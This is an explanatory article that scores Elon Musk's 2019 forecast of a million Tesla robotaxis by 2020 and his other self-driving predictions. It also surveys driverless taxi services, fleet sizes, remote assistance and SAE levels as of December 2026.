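# The 2019 prediction of a million robotaxis by 2020 and the track record of self-driving forecasts

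## The million-robotaxi prediction and how to judge it

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driving it. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, predicted that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. One critic, Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, replied on Twitter that he would eat them if it happened.

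People had been working on driverless cars for decades by 2019. In the comments under his May 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls hearing Ernst Dickmanns announce in 1987 that a car had driven itself on the autobahn outside Munich at 90 kilometres an hour. Three decades later, Waymo (the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project), Uber and others were testing cars on public roads. By Brooks's account, every one of these trials still used a safety driver, an employee in the car who can take over or stop it. Executives kept naming years when safety drivers would no longer be needed. Musk's forecast is a convenient starting point because it gave a number and a year, and there was a rival forecast of zero.

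### What Musk forecast

At Autonomy Day, an event Tesla held for investors in Palo Alto on 22 April 2019, Musk gave a date for each stage of the company's self-driving work. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) closely records the event. Musk said Tesla's software would be "feature complete" by the end of 2019. In June he explained that this meant the car could drive from the owner's garage to the owner's workplace without help, while the owner kept watch, according to CleanTechnica's *Timestamped Summary Of Tesla Shareholder Meeting* (2019). In April he also predicted that by about the second quarter of 2020 Tesla would be confident that the person in the car could stop paying attention, and that regulators in at least some places would agree towards the end of that year. He expected the first working robotaxis, with nobody in them, in 2020 as well.

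Musk first suggested "maybe a year and three months", then said that "next year for sure" Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road", as quoted in Maxim's *Elon Musk Predicts 1 Million Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ By 2020*. He called himself "very confident" but conceded that he sometimes runs late, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* (2019).

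The million figure began as a sales projection. On an earnings call earlier in 2019, covered by Inverse, Musk said that about 300,000 Teslas already had the necessary cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors, and that the number would probably reach a million within 18 months. At Autonomy Day he argued that these cars would become robotaxis. He said Tesla had designed the hardware for that purpose since October 2016 and had just begun putting a much faster computer of its own design in every new car. Only the software was missing, he said, and Tesla could send it to every car at once: "The fleet wakes up with an over-the-air update."

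Musk expected the software to improve quickly because Tesla's neural network learned from its customers' driving, whether or not they had switched on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and no competitor had a fleet of that size to learn from. Owners would then add their cars to a ride-hailing network, and Tesla would keep 25 to 30 percent of the fares. Musk put the gross profit at $30,000 per car per year. When asked where some of the financial figures came from, he said "we just randomly threw some numbers on there", according to a reporter at the event cited in The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

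Musk's one caveat was that he did not expect regulatory approval everywhere in 2020, though he was confident of getting it somewhere. CBS News noted that he did not say where, what rules the cars would need to meet, or how far along Tesla was.

Tesla's shares fell 3.9 percent that day, according to *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* (Reisinger, 2019). In *Here are Elon Musk's wildest predictions about Tesla's self-driving cars*, Hawkins quotes two experts who responded to different parts of the claim. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid thought the new computer looked very impressive if it performed as Tesla claimed. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University compared having the hardware but not the software to owning seeds and still having to plough, plant, nurture and harvest.

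### Brooks's rule and Lee's reply

On 8 May 2019 Brooks saw a tweet predicting a million autonomous taxis on the road by 2020, and he responded with a rule for counting them. A Tesla would count if it had no human safety driver, if members of the public chose the destination and paid, and if it ran on regular streets among human-driven cars. He would do the count on 31 December 2020, and he predicted it would be zero.

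Brooks had reasons for each condition. Uber was aiming for one intervention by a safety driver every 13 miles and had not achieved it, and Brooks pointed out that nobody would accept an ordinary car that broke down so often. Waymo's trial in Phoenix admitted only 400 approved riders. He didn't think a service counted as a taxi if most people could not use it or if it could not take them where a taxi would.

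Lee replied to this tweet with his offer to eat the cars and invited Brooks to take half, which Brooks accepted. The Next Web (2019) printed the exchange and called it a bet, though both men were on the same side and Musk had no part in it. Lee made a more serious point in another tweet the same day, which The Next Web (2019) reproduced in an earlier article. He wrote that full autonomy was "clearly far away" and that the industry would do better to build useful semi-autonomous products than to set high goals and miss them.

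When the day came, Brooks tweeted, "And the answer is … zero!" (quoted in Fioretti, 2021, *This year, let's talk electric, not driverless*).

Brooks held Waymo to a stricter standard than the one he had set for Tesla in his 2019 tweet. In October 2020, Waymo opened a taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, with no employee in the car. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) refused to call it driverless because Waymo still had people overseeing the cars remotely. Someone applying only the tweet's conditions could reasonably have counted the service. Tesla's total was zero by either standard, but the choice of standard matters a great deal for dating the arrival of robotaxis in general.

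### Levels, areas and remote staff

Most disputes of this kind are about what the car can do and what a person still has to do. Nearly everyone in the industry describes this using a scale published by the engineering body SAE International.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does everything else |
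| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within set places and conditions | Nothing, inside those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could drive | Nothing |

Unlike unsupervised software, supervised software needs a person watching and ready to take over. A supervised car may finish a hundred trips in a row without help and still be at Level 2, because its maker relies on the person in the seat to catch any mistake on the next one. Tesla's product had been called "Full Self-Driving" for years when Dealership Guy (2024) listed it at Level 2.

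A Level 4 service runs inside a geofence, the boundary of the mapped area where the company lets its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. A taxi business can operate within a geofence, since plenty of people want rides that begin and end in the same city. Musk set Tesla a harder task than running taxis requires. He told the investors that a car that needs a geofence does not have "real self-driving", and Hawkins reported the promise as Level 5 with no geofence.

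Remote assistance means that staff outside the car respond to its requests for help or send it instructions when its software can't resolve a situation, such as how to get around a blocked lane. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers from afar. Brooks treats both as a human in the loop. That seems too strict as a test of whether a car is driverless, because a car with remote assistance still does its own moment-to-moment steering and braking. But he is right to worry about cost, since a company saves nothing by removing the driver if each car needs its own full-time overseer. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) now names the rate of human intervention as the key measure for the American services because, he argues, it will determine whether they make money.

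### Two readings of the million

Musk's sentence most plainly means a million cars in taxi service. He said "robotaxis on the road", described the network they would join and the fares they would earn, and expected some to be driving with nobody inside within the year. On that reading, Tesla had none of the million robotaxis he predicted.

A weaker reading of the prediction is that a million cars would be able to work as robotaxis once Tesla and the regulators allowed it. Musk adopted this reading within two months. At Tesla's annual meeting in June 2019, he said the company would have "a million cars capable of self-driving" in 2020 but would still need approval, according to Highways Magazine's *Elon Musk ‘downplays’ his claims of a 2020 robotaxi fleet* (2019). He also suggested a ride service with people at the wheel for practice, "sort of a supervised robot taxi". The investor Gabe Hoffman,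 who had long bet against Tesla's shares, called this backtracking. Teslarati disagreed and thought Musk had only repeated the plan.

Teslarati is partly right. Reporters were already using the softer version in April. Reisinger wrote on the evening of the event that Musk expected more than a million cars to have the technology ready by mid-2020. Musk himself moved between describing what Tesla would install and what the cars would be able to do. According to CleanTechnica, he promised over a million cars with "Full Self Driving computer, hardware, everything" while discussing the new computer. Hawkins quotes him promising a million cars with "full self-driving, software... everything".

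Musk came close if only hardware counts. Tesla reported delivering roughly 870,000 cars in 2019 and 2020. Together with the 300,000 already on the road, more than a million cars had the right cameras and sensors by the end of 2020. But at most about 800,000 had left the factory with the new computer, and older cars needed their computers replaced.

But a car is capable of self-driving only if its software can drive it unsupervised, and no Tesla on sale in 2020 had such software. Later reporting also weakens the hardware claim. Shortly before Tesla began its own taxi service, Fortune (2025) tied unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the company's fourth-generation computer, which Tesla introduced years after the 2019 promise. The forecast therefore fails on the softer reading too, although by a smaller margin.

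The caveat about regulators does not excuse the miss, because unfinished software, rather than a wait for approval, held Tesla back in 2020. Musk had said that Tesla itself would be satisfied by mid-2020 that nobody needed to watch the road, and this step required no official's agreement. The *List of predictions for autonomous Tesla vehicles by Elon Musk* shows that in July 2020 he was still promising the "basic functionality" of Level 5 for later that year. Hawkins had also argued in April 2019 that no law then stood in Tesla's way, provided that its cars met the federal safety standards. Approval might have become the obstacle eventually.

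### Horizon, slip and open misses

One measure for comparing this forecast with others is its horizon, the time between a forecast and its deadline. Musk spoke on 22 April 2019, and "next year" ended on 31 December 2020, so the horizon was about 20 months. His "maybe a year and three months" would make it 15, but it is fairer to hold him to the later date.

A forecast's slip is the time between the date it named and the date the event happened. The forecast of a million Tesla robotaxis is an open miss, meaning its deadline has passed and the event has still not happened, so only a minimum slip is known. By early December 2026 that minimum was five years and eleven months, or about three and a half times the original horizon.

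Open misses are hard to include in an average error. Leaving them out keeps only the forecasts that eventually came true, which makes forecasters look better than they were. Including them at their current minimum still understates the error, because the minimum grows every day. It is safest to count them separately and give the minimum alongside.

The length of the delay also depends on which event counts as fulfilling the prediction. Musk's more modest claim was that Tesla would have its first working robotaxis in 2020. Tesla began selling rides in Austin in June 2025, with a planned starting fleet of 10 to 20 cars (Mathews, 2025). On the company's July call, Musk described these as its first drives for paying customers with "no one in the driver's seat" (MarketBeat, 2025). If that launch counts, the delay was about four and a half years. However, a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger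 seat on those early rides to monitor the car. A service that needs a safety monitor is not driverless and also fails Brooks's rule, so the true delay is longer.

### Three events that share a name

People who ask when self-driving cars will arrive may mean any of three events. One is the launch of the first driverless service, which requires one company to operate at Level 4 in one area. Another is driverless service in many cities, with enough cars to compete with ordinary taxis. For that, the technology must work and be cheap, and companies must get permission and build depots in each city. The third is a car that people can buy and that drives itself anywhere, which requires Level 5.

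These events can be decades apart, and people often confuse a forecast of one with a forecast of another. A reader of Brooks's May 2019 post collected statements by Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project and then ran the start-up Aurora. Because Urmson expected small deployments within five years, the reader concluded that he more or less agreed with Musk. Brooks had quoted Urmson as saying that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to spread across the roads. Urmson had made both forecasts, once in a single sentence, and they were consistent because he expected limited services soon and widespread use much later.

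Musk's forecast combined all three events. It required a fleet of a million, mostly customers' own cars, with no limits on where they could drive. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about when a limited service could open, and Waymo opened one in Chandler before Musk's deadline passed.

Lee's own forecasts are more cautious but have the same problem. In October 2018 he told an audience in New York that driverless cars might be one percent safer than humans at launch and about 80 percent better five years later, according to the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order* (2018). He gave no launch year in that passage, so the forecast's timing can't be judged. In January 2019 he said that driving jobs would see more disruption in 15 to 25 years, as *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years* (Reisinger,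 2019) reported. That means 2034 to 2044, so it is too early to judge this forecast.

His fullest forecast came in a talk posted in December 2021, *Kai Fu Lee: A.I. vehicles are 20 years away*. He said Level 5 was probably about 20 years off, which puts it around 2041. For the next ten years, he expected autonomous vehicles to move into steadily harder settings, starting with highways and fixed-route buses, and work on robotaxis would come after that. The Level 5 forecast can't be judged yet. The order was already wrong when he gave it, because Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public for more than a year.

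Lee seems to have gone wrong by tying robotaxis too closely to the hardest driving conditions. He expected a long wait because of small mountain roads, earthquake damage and babies crawling across the street. In Mind Matters' *COSM 2021* (2021), a report on another talk from that autumn, he says he firmly believes that true autonomy will require changes to highways and city infrastructure. He may yet be right about cars that can go anywhere, but Waymo avoided many of those cases by choosing where its cars would drive, and it used streets that hadn't been rebuilt for them.

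## Driverless services in operation by December 2026

By December 2026, the public could ride in cars with nobody at the wheel in parts of about 15 American metropolitan areas, in several Chinese cities, and in the centres of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Each service operates only within its own mapped area. Some of the dates and counts used here to judge the forecasts are less certain than they appear.

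### Phoenix, San Francisco and the end of Cruise

The earliest defensible date for a driverless taxi service open to the American public is October 2020, when Waymo opened its service in Chandler. San Francisco came next, led by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in June 2022. In his scorecard of January 2026, Brooks credits Cruise with the first regular service in the downtown of a major American city, through an app that anyone could download. He recalls that at first the cars stopped running at any hint of fog, which is common in San Francisco.

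Cruise lost its lead in October 2023, when a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and a Cruise car then dragged her along the road beneath it. According to Brooks, the company was not entirely open about this and other safety problems. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it permanently in December 2024.

The reversal makes forecasts harder to score. A prediction that driverless taxis would arrive in San Francisco in 2023 would have looked right in September and doubtful by November. But Waymo was running there too, and in June 2024 it dropped its waiting list and let anyone in the city book a ride. The prediction would still have turned out right, but because of Waymo rather than the company that had seemed to fulfil it.

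### Waymo since 2024

At the end of 2024 Waymo served Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In 2025 it added Austin and Atlanta, where riders book through Uber and may get a human driver instead. All its other openings came in 2026.

Brooks reproduces city-by-city estimates of Waymo's fleet for August 2025 that total about 1,800 cars. By October 2026 the fleet had more than doubled. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put it at 4,000, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, gave a range of 4,000 to 4,500.

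Counts of the cities Waymo serves differ by one or two. The company opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) put the new total at 13 metropolitan areas, although its table has 14 rows, and it reached 15 by counting San José separately from San Francisco. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), published a day after the openings, counted 14. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) counted 15 in eight states. City boundaries explain part of the difference, but Waymo may also have opened somewhere else in September, because the 14 places in Herger's table are in only seven states.

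A service's opening also doesn't mean that everyone can use it right away. Compton reported that Waymo was admitting riders gradually in the three cities where it opened in September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up.

Whether several forecasts were right depends on when a tenth large American city gained a public driverless service. That happened between January and the end of August 2026. Waymo finished 2025 with five cities, and counting the free rides that Amazon's company Zoox was giving in Las Vegas would make six at most. Before the September openings, Waymo was already in 11 of the places Herger lists: the first five plus Miami, Nashville, Dallas, Orlando, Houston and San Antonio. Excluding Orlando as too small still leaves ten, and under a stricter definition of a large city, the addition of Denver and San Diego on 1 September would still put the date in 2026.

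These services cover about one two-thousandth of the land area of the United States. The operating areas in Herger's table add up to roughly 1,600 square miles, and Waymo added nearly 250 more in late October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Most of the area they cover is in warm places. Denver is the first of Waymo's cities with regular heavy snow, and the company has not yet carried the public through a full winter there.

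The most reliable count of rides comes from California, where operators must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Using this data, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50 percent more than in September 2025. But rides fell 3 percent from the second quarter to the third, to 4.08 million. Hubbard links the dip to Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

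Stumpf gives more than half a million paid rides a week nationwide, or a little over two million a month. The four million in Herger's title is probably too high. He scaled it up from 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, a number that is hard to reconcile with the state's figure of 1.53 million for all of California, since Waymo has another 900 cars in Los Angeles.

Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a rider in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars to prepare new areas.

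### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla opened its Austin service on 22 June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. Brooks notes that the monitor sometimes had to move to the driver's seat, which turned the robotaxi into an ordinary Tesla with a person supervising it. In January 2026 Tesla began sending out some of its Austin cars with no employee inside. That is the fair date for the company's first robotaxis, so Musk's more modest claim missed by a little over five years.

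Tesla then expanded faster, starting unsupervised service in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and in Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. This brought the total to eight metropolitan areas, though in most of them the service covers only a small part of the city. Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service is not driverless, because every taxi there still has a safety driver.

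Texas vehicle records listed 1,958 Tesla robotaxis on 4 December 2026, including 1,224 Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a steering wheel or pedals that had begun carrying passengers in September. The register overstates the working fleet because it lists cars that are allowed to run without a driver, whether or not they do. Waymo had 1,297 cars on the same register in November, but the September figures in Herger's table put its fleet in the four Texas cities at around 500. If the same ratio held for Tesla, about 750 of its registered cars would be in service.

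Tesla's robotaxis had driven a total of 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October 2026. Waymo's cars drive that far in about six days, based on the 50 million autonomous miles they add each quarter according to the El Español headline *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

Zoox runs purpose-built cars without driver controls in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026 its rides were free, and passengers had to apply for them. Its cars have strictly counted as robotaxis only since August 2026, when it began charging for rides in Las Vegas.

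### China and a world total

Three Chinese companies run robotaxis on a scale comparable with the American ones. Pony.ai had 2,768 at the end of September 2026, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The company's operating area in Guangzhou now exceeds 1,000 square kilometres. In September it began driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb, Croatia.

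WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reported more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. More than 90 percent of the company's robotaxi revenue came from outside China, although most of the fleet was in the country. In China each car completed an average of 21 rides a day, and WeRide said its Guangzhou operation now covered its costs per vehicle.

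The third company is Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine and the robotaxi service Apollo Go. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报*, a news article on Baidu's third-quarter results, that Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and driven about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the quarter. The city count includes places where Baidu is only testing, such as London and Hong Kong, so it is not comparable with Waymo's 15.

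Baidu's results give the distance Apollo Go's cars drove but not the size of the fleet, which can be roughly estimated from Waymo's figures. Waymo's 4,000 cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, or about 20,000 kilometres each. If Apollo Go's cars each drove as far, there would be about 1,700 of them. There would be more if each car drove less, which is plausible in slow city traffic.

| Operator | Robotaxis | Date | What the number is |
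|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 | October 2026 | Press report of the fleet |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | 30 September 2026 | Company results |
| WeRide | over 2,300 | 31 October 2026 | Company results |
| Tesla | at most 1,958 in Texas | 4 December 2026 | State registrations |
| Apollo Go | about 1,700 | Third quarter 2026 | Estimate from distance driven |

The total is a little under 13,000, but it could be off by several thousand in either direction. The Chinese fleets probably include cars in cities where the companies are still testing, and the sum leaves out Zoox, some smaller operators and Tesla's cars in Florida. These errors are small compared with the million robotaxis Musk predicted for Tesla alone. All the companies together had about 1.3 percent of that number, and Tesla had at most a few tenths of one percent.

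### What a private buyer can get

No car on sale can yet drive itself everywhere. The software Tesla sells its customers, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), still requires a driver to supervise it. In October 2026 the company promised that owners would be able to add their cars to its robotaxi fleet in 2027.

Some Chinese cars may be slightly more automated. WeRide has delivered more than 100,000 units of a driving system for models such as the Aion i60, and it rates the system "L2++/L3". The SAE scale has no L2++ grade, and even Level 3 requires a driver who is ready to take over. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that nobody was claiming to have Level 5.

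This gap is easy to overlook because the phrase "self-driving car" has changed its meaning. Brooks points out that it once meant a family car that would take its owner wherever he told it to go, and now means a taxi service. The change makes old forecasts look more accurate than they were. An executive who promised a driverless car in every garage can point to a taxi in Phoenix and claim to have been right, even though the taxi is a different product.

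### What the remote staff do

Brooks describes how remote assistance looks to a bystander. In November 2025 a delivery truck was unloading outside his house, on a steep and narrow San Francisco street, with a pallet sticking out from its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks thought it would hit the load and perhaps the delivery driver, so he walked toward the car until it backed off. He had to do this three times. The car then sat still for a while, turned partway uphill, paused, and drove back the way it had come.

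Brooks infers that the car had called a remote operator, who picked a spot on the road for it, probably with a mouse click. Once it reached that spot, the car planned the rest of the route. On this account, nobody steered it remotely, but a person decided that it should turn round, which Brooks thinks any human driver would have thought of at once.

Remote assistance can break down when too many cars request help at once, as happened in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. A power cut that began late in the morning had spread across much of the city by nightfall, and the traffic lights went dark. Drivers there must treat a dark signal as a stop sign for every direction. Stationary Waymos blocked one busy intersection after another.

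Three days later, Waymo said in a statement that Brooks quotes that its cars can apply the rule for dark signals but may "request a confirmation check" from staff before they go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. Waymo paused the service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

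In the third quarter of 2026, with a bigger fleet, Waymo's remote staff dealt with about 1,750 stops a day across California. If a quarter of the 7,000 crossings had prompted a question, one city would have produced that many within hours. A company can staff for the ordinary rate because cars usually run into trouble independently, but a power cut causes the same problem for every car at once. An earthquake would do the same and might also cut the phone network the staff rely on.

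Waymo said it would update the software so that its cars know about an outage and can proceed "more decisively". Brooks regards the confirmation check as a debugging feature that Waymo should have outgrown before it deployed cars on this scale. He is harsher about Waymo's promise to give police and firefighters further training on how to deal with its cars, arguing that emergency workers will have more than enough to do in a disaster.

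Waymo also pays for in-person help. Gig workers get about $20 a time, through an app called Honk, for small jobs a taxi driver would normally do, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

### Whether these services are driverless

Brooks accepts that a remote adviser is not the same as a driver who grabs the wheel. But he argues that Level 4 was supposed to mean a car that needs no human help within its limits, and these cars still need it. He writes that they look like Level 4 to an outside observer but are somewhat less in reality. After Cruise admitted that people had intervened a few percent of the time, he decided to assume the same of Waymo until it clearly said otherwise.

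Waymo says the car does the driving and staff respond to its requests for help. This is consistent with Waymo's account of the power cut, in which the cars had the right rule and were requesting confirmation. The SAE's definitions also support Waymo's position. The 2021 edition of the scale describes remote assistance as information or advice for a car that is driving itself, and does not class giving that advice as driving. The position would be weaker if staff often drove the cars remotely. Stumpf writes that Waymo needs teleoperators to steer cars out of traffic jams. That would be remote driving, which Waymo's statement on the power cut does not describe.

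How often the cars need help is now partly documented. Brooks reported a belief that they needed it every few miles. In the California data that Hubbard analysed, Waymo had 161,824 remote assistance stops in 33.3 million miles during the third quarter of 2026. That is one stop every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. With some 2,100 Waymo cars in the state, each car needed help a little less than once a day on average. The data count only stops, so they may miss questions that staff answer while a car is moving, and those could be as frequent as Brooks reported. Even so, the recorded stops would require far fewer than one overseer per car.

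The same data partly support his worry about cost. The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. As Hubbard observes, the work grows with miles driven rather than rides sold, so Waymo also pays for help on empty trips.

Waymo has the better case on what "driverless" means, but Brooks has the better case on what the early forecasts led people to expect, which was a car that needed no support staff. The Chandler service counts as the first driverless service if the word means that the car does the driving. If it means that no person ever has to help, none of the driverless taxi forecasts whose dates have passed has come true yet.

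## Elon Musk's dated forecasts, 2013 to 2026

Between September 2013 and January 2026, Musk made at least 37 forecasts of when Teslas would drive themselves, on earnings calls, on stage, in interviews and online. He made them both before and after his April 2019 robotaxi prediction. The series is better evidence of his habits as a forecaster than any single miss, because he was predicting much the same event each time and had more experience with the problem to draw on.

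### Two met, three partly met, 28 missed

By 5 December 2026, the dates of 33 of these forecasts had passed. Musk met two, partly met three and missed 28. A forecast counts here as met if what he described happened by the date he gave, partly met if a substantial part of it did, and missed otherwise. If he named only a year, the deadline is 31 December of that year.

Some of the 28 misses are related. Three date from May and July 2023 and concern the end of that year, and two come from a single TED talk in April 2017. Another, from January 2024, was about what rival carmakers would come to believe about Tesla's software. People write down bold claims more often than dull ones, so two in 33 probably understates how often Musk is right about Tesla's plans in general. Still, at least one forecast about the cars themselves fell due and failed in every year from 2015 to 2023, and again in 2025.

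### A shrinking horizon and a receding event

In October 2014 Musk predicted that in 2023, about nine years away, a Tesla owner would be able to fall asleep in the car and wake up at the destination. A year later he predicted full autonomy in about three years.

The table tracks the forecast from then on. No Tesla on sale can yet drive itself unsupervised, so all ten entries have missed their dates and remain unfulfilled. The last column shows the minimum delay for each as of 5 December 2026.

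| Forecast made | What Musk predicted | Due | Horizon | Slip so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | October 2018 | 36 months | 8 years 1 month |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | December 2017 | 24 months | 8 years 11 months |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy in under two years, with regulators taking at least another year | June 2018 | 24 months | 8 years 5 months |
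| April 2017 | Drivers able to sleep at the wheel in about two years | April 2019 | 24 months | 7 years 7 months |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution next year | December 2019 | 14 months | 6 years 11 months |
| July 2020 | Basic functionality for Level 5 this year | December 2020 | 6 months | 5 years 11 months |
| January 2021 | A car that drives itself more reliably than a human this year | December 2021 | 11 months | 4 years 11 months |
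| April 2022 | Cameras and neural networks that match or exceed human drivers this year | December 2022 | 8 months | 3 years 11 months |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy this year | December 2023 | 8 months | 2 years 11 months |
| April 2025 | Sleeping in the car in many American cities by the end of the year | December 2025 | 8 months | 11 months |

As an event approaches, a forecaster who is right about it keeps the same due date, so the time left until that date shrinks. Musk's forecasts went from 36 months ahead in 2015 to six months ahead in 2020, but his due date also moved later. Over the nine and a half years between the first and last forecasts in the table, it slipped by a little over seven years.

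Since July 2020, the horizon has also stopped shrinking. Every later forecast in the table was for the end of the year in which Musk made it, so the horizons range from eight to 11 months only because he spoke in different months. The shorter forecasts also slipped more relative to their horizons. The October 2015 forecast has so far slipped by about 2.7 times its horizon, and the July 2020 forecast by nearly 12 times.

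Musk's 2020 promise of "basic functionality" was weaker than his 2017 promise that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel, and a generous scorer might give him some credit for it. But a Level 5 car doesn't need anyone to watch the road, and Tesla's customers still had to watch it.

The date moved again in October 2026, when Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said customers' cars would get unsupervised software "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). The end of that quarter was about eight months away, as far ahead as the dates Musk gave in his 2022, 2023 and 2025 forecasts.

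### The coast-to-coast drive

Musk also promised that a Tesla would make one demonstration drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York, without anyone touching the controls or even plugging in the charger. This was a much easier goal than a self-driving car for every customer. In October 2016 he said it would happen by the end of 2017, and in April 2017 he repeated the promise for that November or December. In February 2018, after Tesla had missed both dates, he said it could probably make the drive in three months, or "six months at the outside", but it missed that deadline too.

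The missed demonstration drive deserved more attention than it got. A demonstration has to work only once, and the company can choose the route, wait for good weather and try again if the car fails. A car sold to drive without supervision has to work on nearly every trip, for millions of owners, on roads Tesla did not choose. Missing the easier target should have pushed back the date for the harder one, but in March 2018, a month after giving his third date for the drive, Musk said that self-driving would cover "all modes of driving" by the end of 2019.

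### Forecasts that came true, or nearly

Musk's earliest successful forecast was about Autopilot. In October 2014 he said that a Tesla would probably be "90-percent capable of autopilot" the following year, and "for sure" on highways. Tesla released Autopilot for highways on time, in October 2015, although the driver still had to supervise. There is no sign that the cars handled 90 percent of their owners' miles.

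In August 2022 Musk hoped to have self-driving in wide release, at least in the United States, by the end of the year. That November Tesla opened the test version of Full Self-Driving to every owner in North America who had paid for it, but drivers still had to supervise the software.

Musk forecast one event almost to the day. In June 2025 he said that on the 28th a Tesla would drive itself from the end of the production line to a customer's house. By that date, a Model Y had driven the roughly 15 miles from the Austin factory to its owner's apartment building with nobody aboard and, according to Musk, no remote assistance. Tesla then put the car back on the supervised software. This was a single driverless trip that the company could prepare for, and Musk gave the date less than three weeks ahead.

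The other forecast he met was from January 2026, when he said Cybercab production would start in April. It did, at a rate he described as "very slow". In October 2024 he had said Tesla was aiming for at least two million Cybercabs a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Tesla put its installed capacity for the model at more than 125,000 a year, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Chinese news report on Tesla's results.

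These successful forecasts were about steps that were largely up to Tesla, such as opening a production line or releasing a test version, and Musk could see how far along the work was. He has done far worse at predicting when the software will be reliable enough to drive without human supervision.

### When Tesla's supervisors left the car

The Austin launch falls between these two kinds of forecast. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would start a paid service there in June with "no one in the car". Fortune (2025) reported that this was far earlier than analysts and industry insiders had thought realistic. The service did open in June, but with a safety monitor in each car, and Fortune (2025) reported on launch day that Tesla was also watching the cars remotely. Rides cost a flat $4.20, and at first only invited riders could take them.

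Tesla's first paid rides with nobody supervising inside the car began on 22 January 2026. Musk announced them in a post that day, a month after saying that Tesla was testing empty cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reported that Elluswamy said only "a few" of the fleet's cars would run this way at first, and InsideEVs took his post as confirmation that the rides were open to the public. Tesla had charged for rides in Austin since the launch, and its later figures count miles without a monitor as paid customer travel, so it is reasonable to treat these rides as paid.

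How far supervision ended that day is less clear. In April, Electrek (2026) wrote that Tesla had offered very few rides it called unsupervised, and that people were often supervising those from outside the car. If staff nearby could stop the taxi, then supervision moved outside the car in January 2026 and ended at some later date that Tesla has not given.

### Months late on the first ride, far short on scale

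Musk's recent forecasts of the first event came close. In January 2025 he promised empty cars in June, and they arrived just under seven months late. He also said several times in 2025 that unsupervised rides would begin before the end of the year, and they began in the first few cars 22 days late. His October 2024 forecast covered both Texas and California in 2025. The rides began three weeks late in Texas, but Tesla's taxis in California still had safety drivers in December 2026.

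Transport Topics, reporting the January launch, called other predictions from the same year "much further off the mark". The best known came on Tesla's July 2025 earnings call, when Musk said the company would probably have autonomous ride-hailing for half the US population, about 170 million people, by the end of the year. When the year ended, every Tesla taxi in Austin still had a monitor, so by a strict count the number of people covered was zero. Even if monitored rides counted and the service had reached all of the roughly 2.5 million people in the Austin metropolitan area, which it had not, Tesla would have fallen short by a factor of nearly 70.

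Three months after that call, Musk said there would be "500 or more" cars in the Austin area by the end of 2025. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) found that on 9 June 2026 the entire robotaxi fleet was 59 cars across three Texas cities. The number became public only because Texas had begun to require its disclosure. Tesla's Texas registrations have since grown to nearly 2,000, so this forecast may prove about a year late, a short delay compared with his other forecasts.

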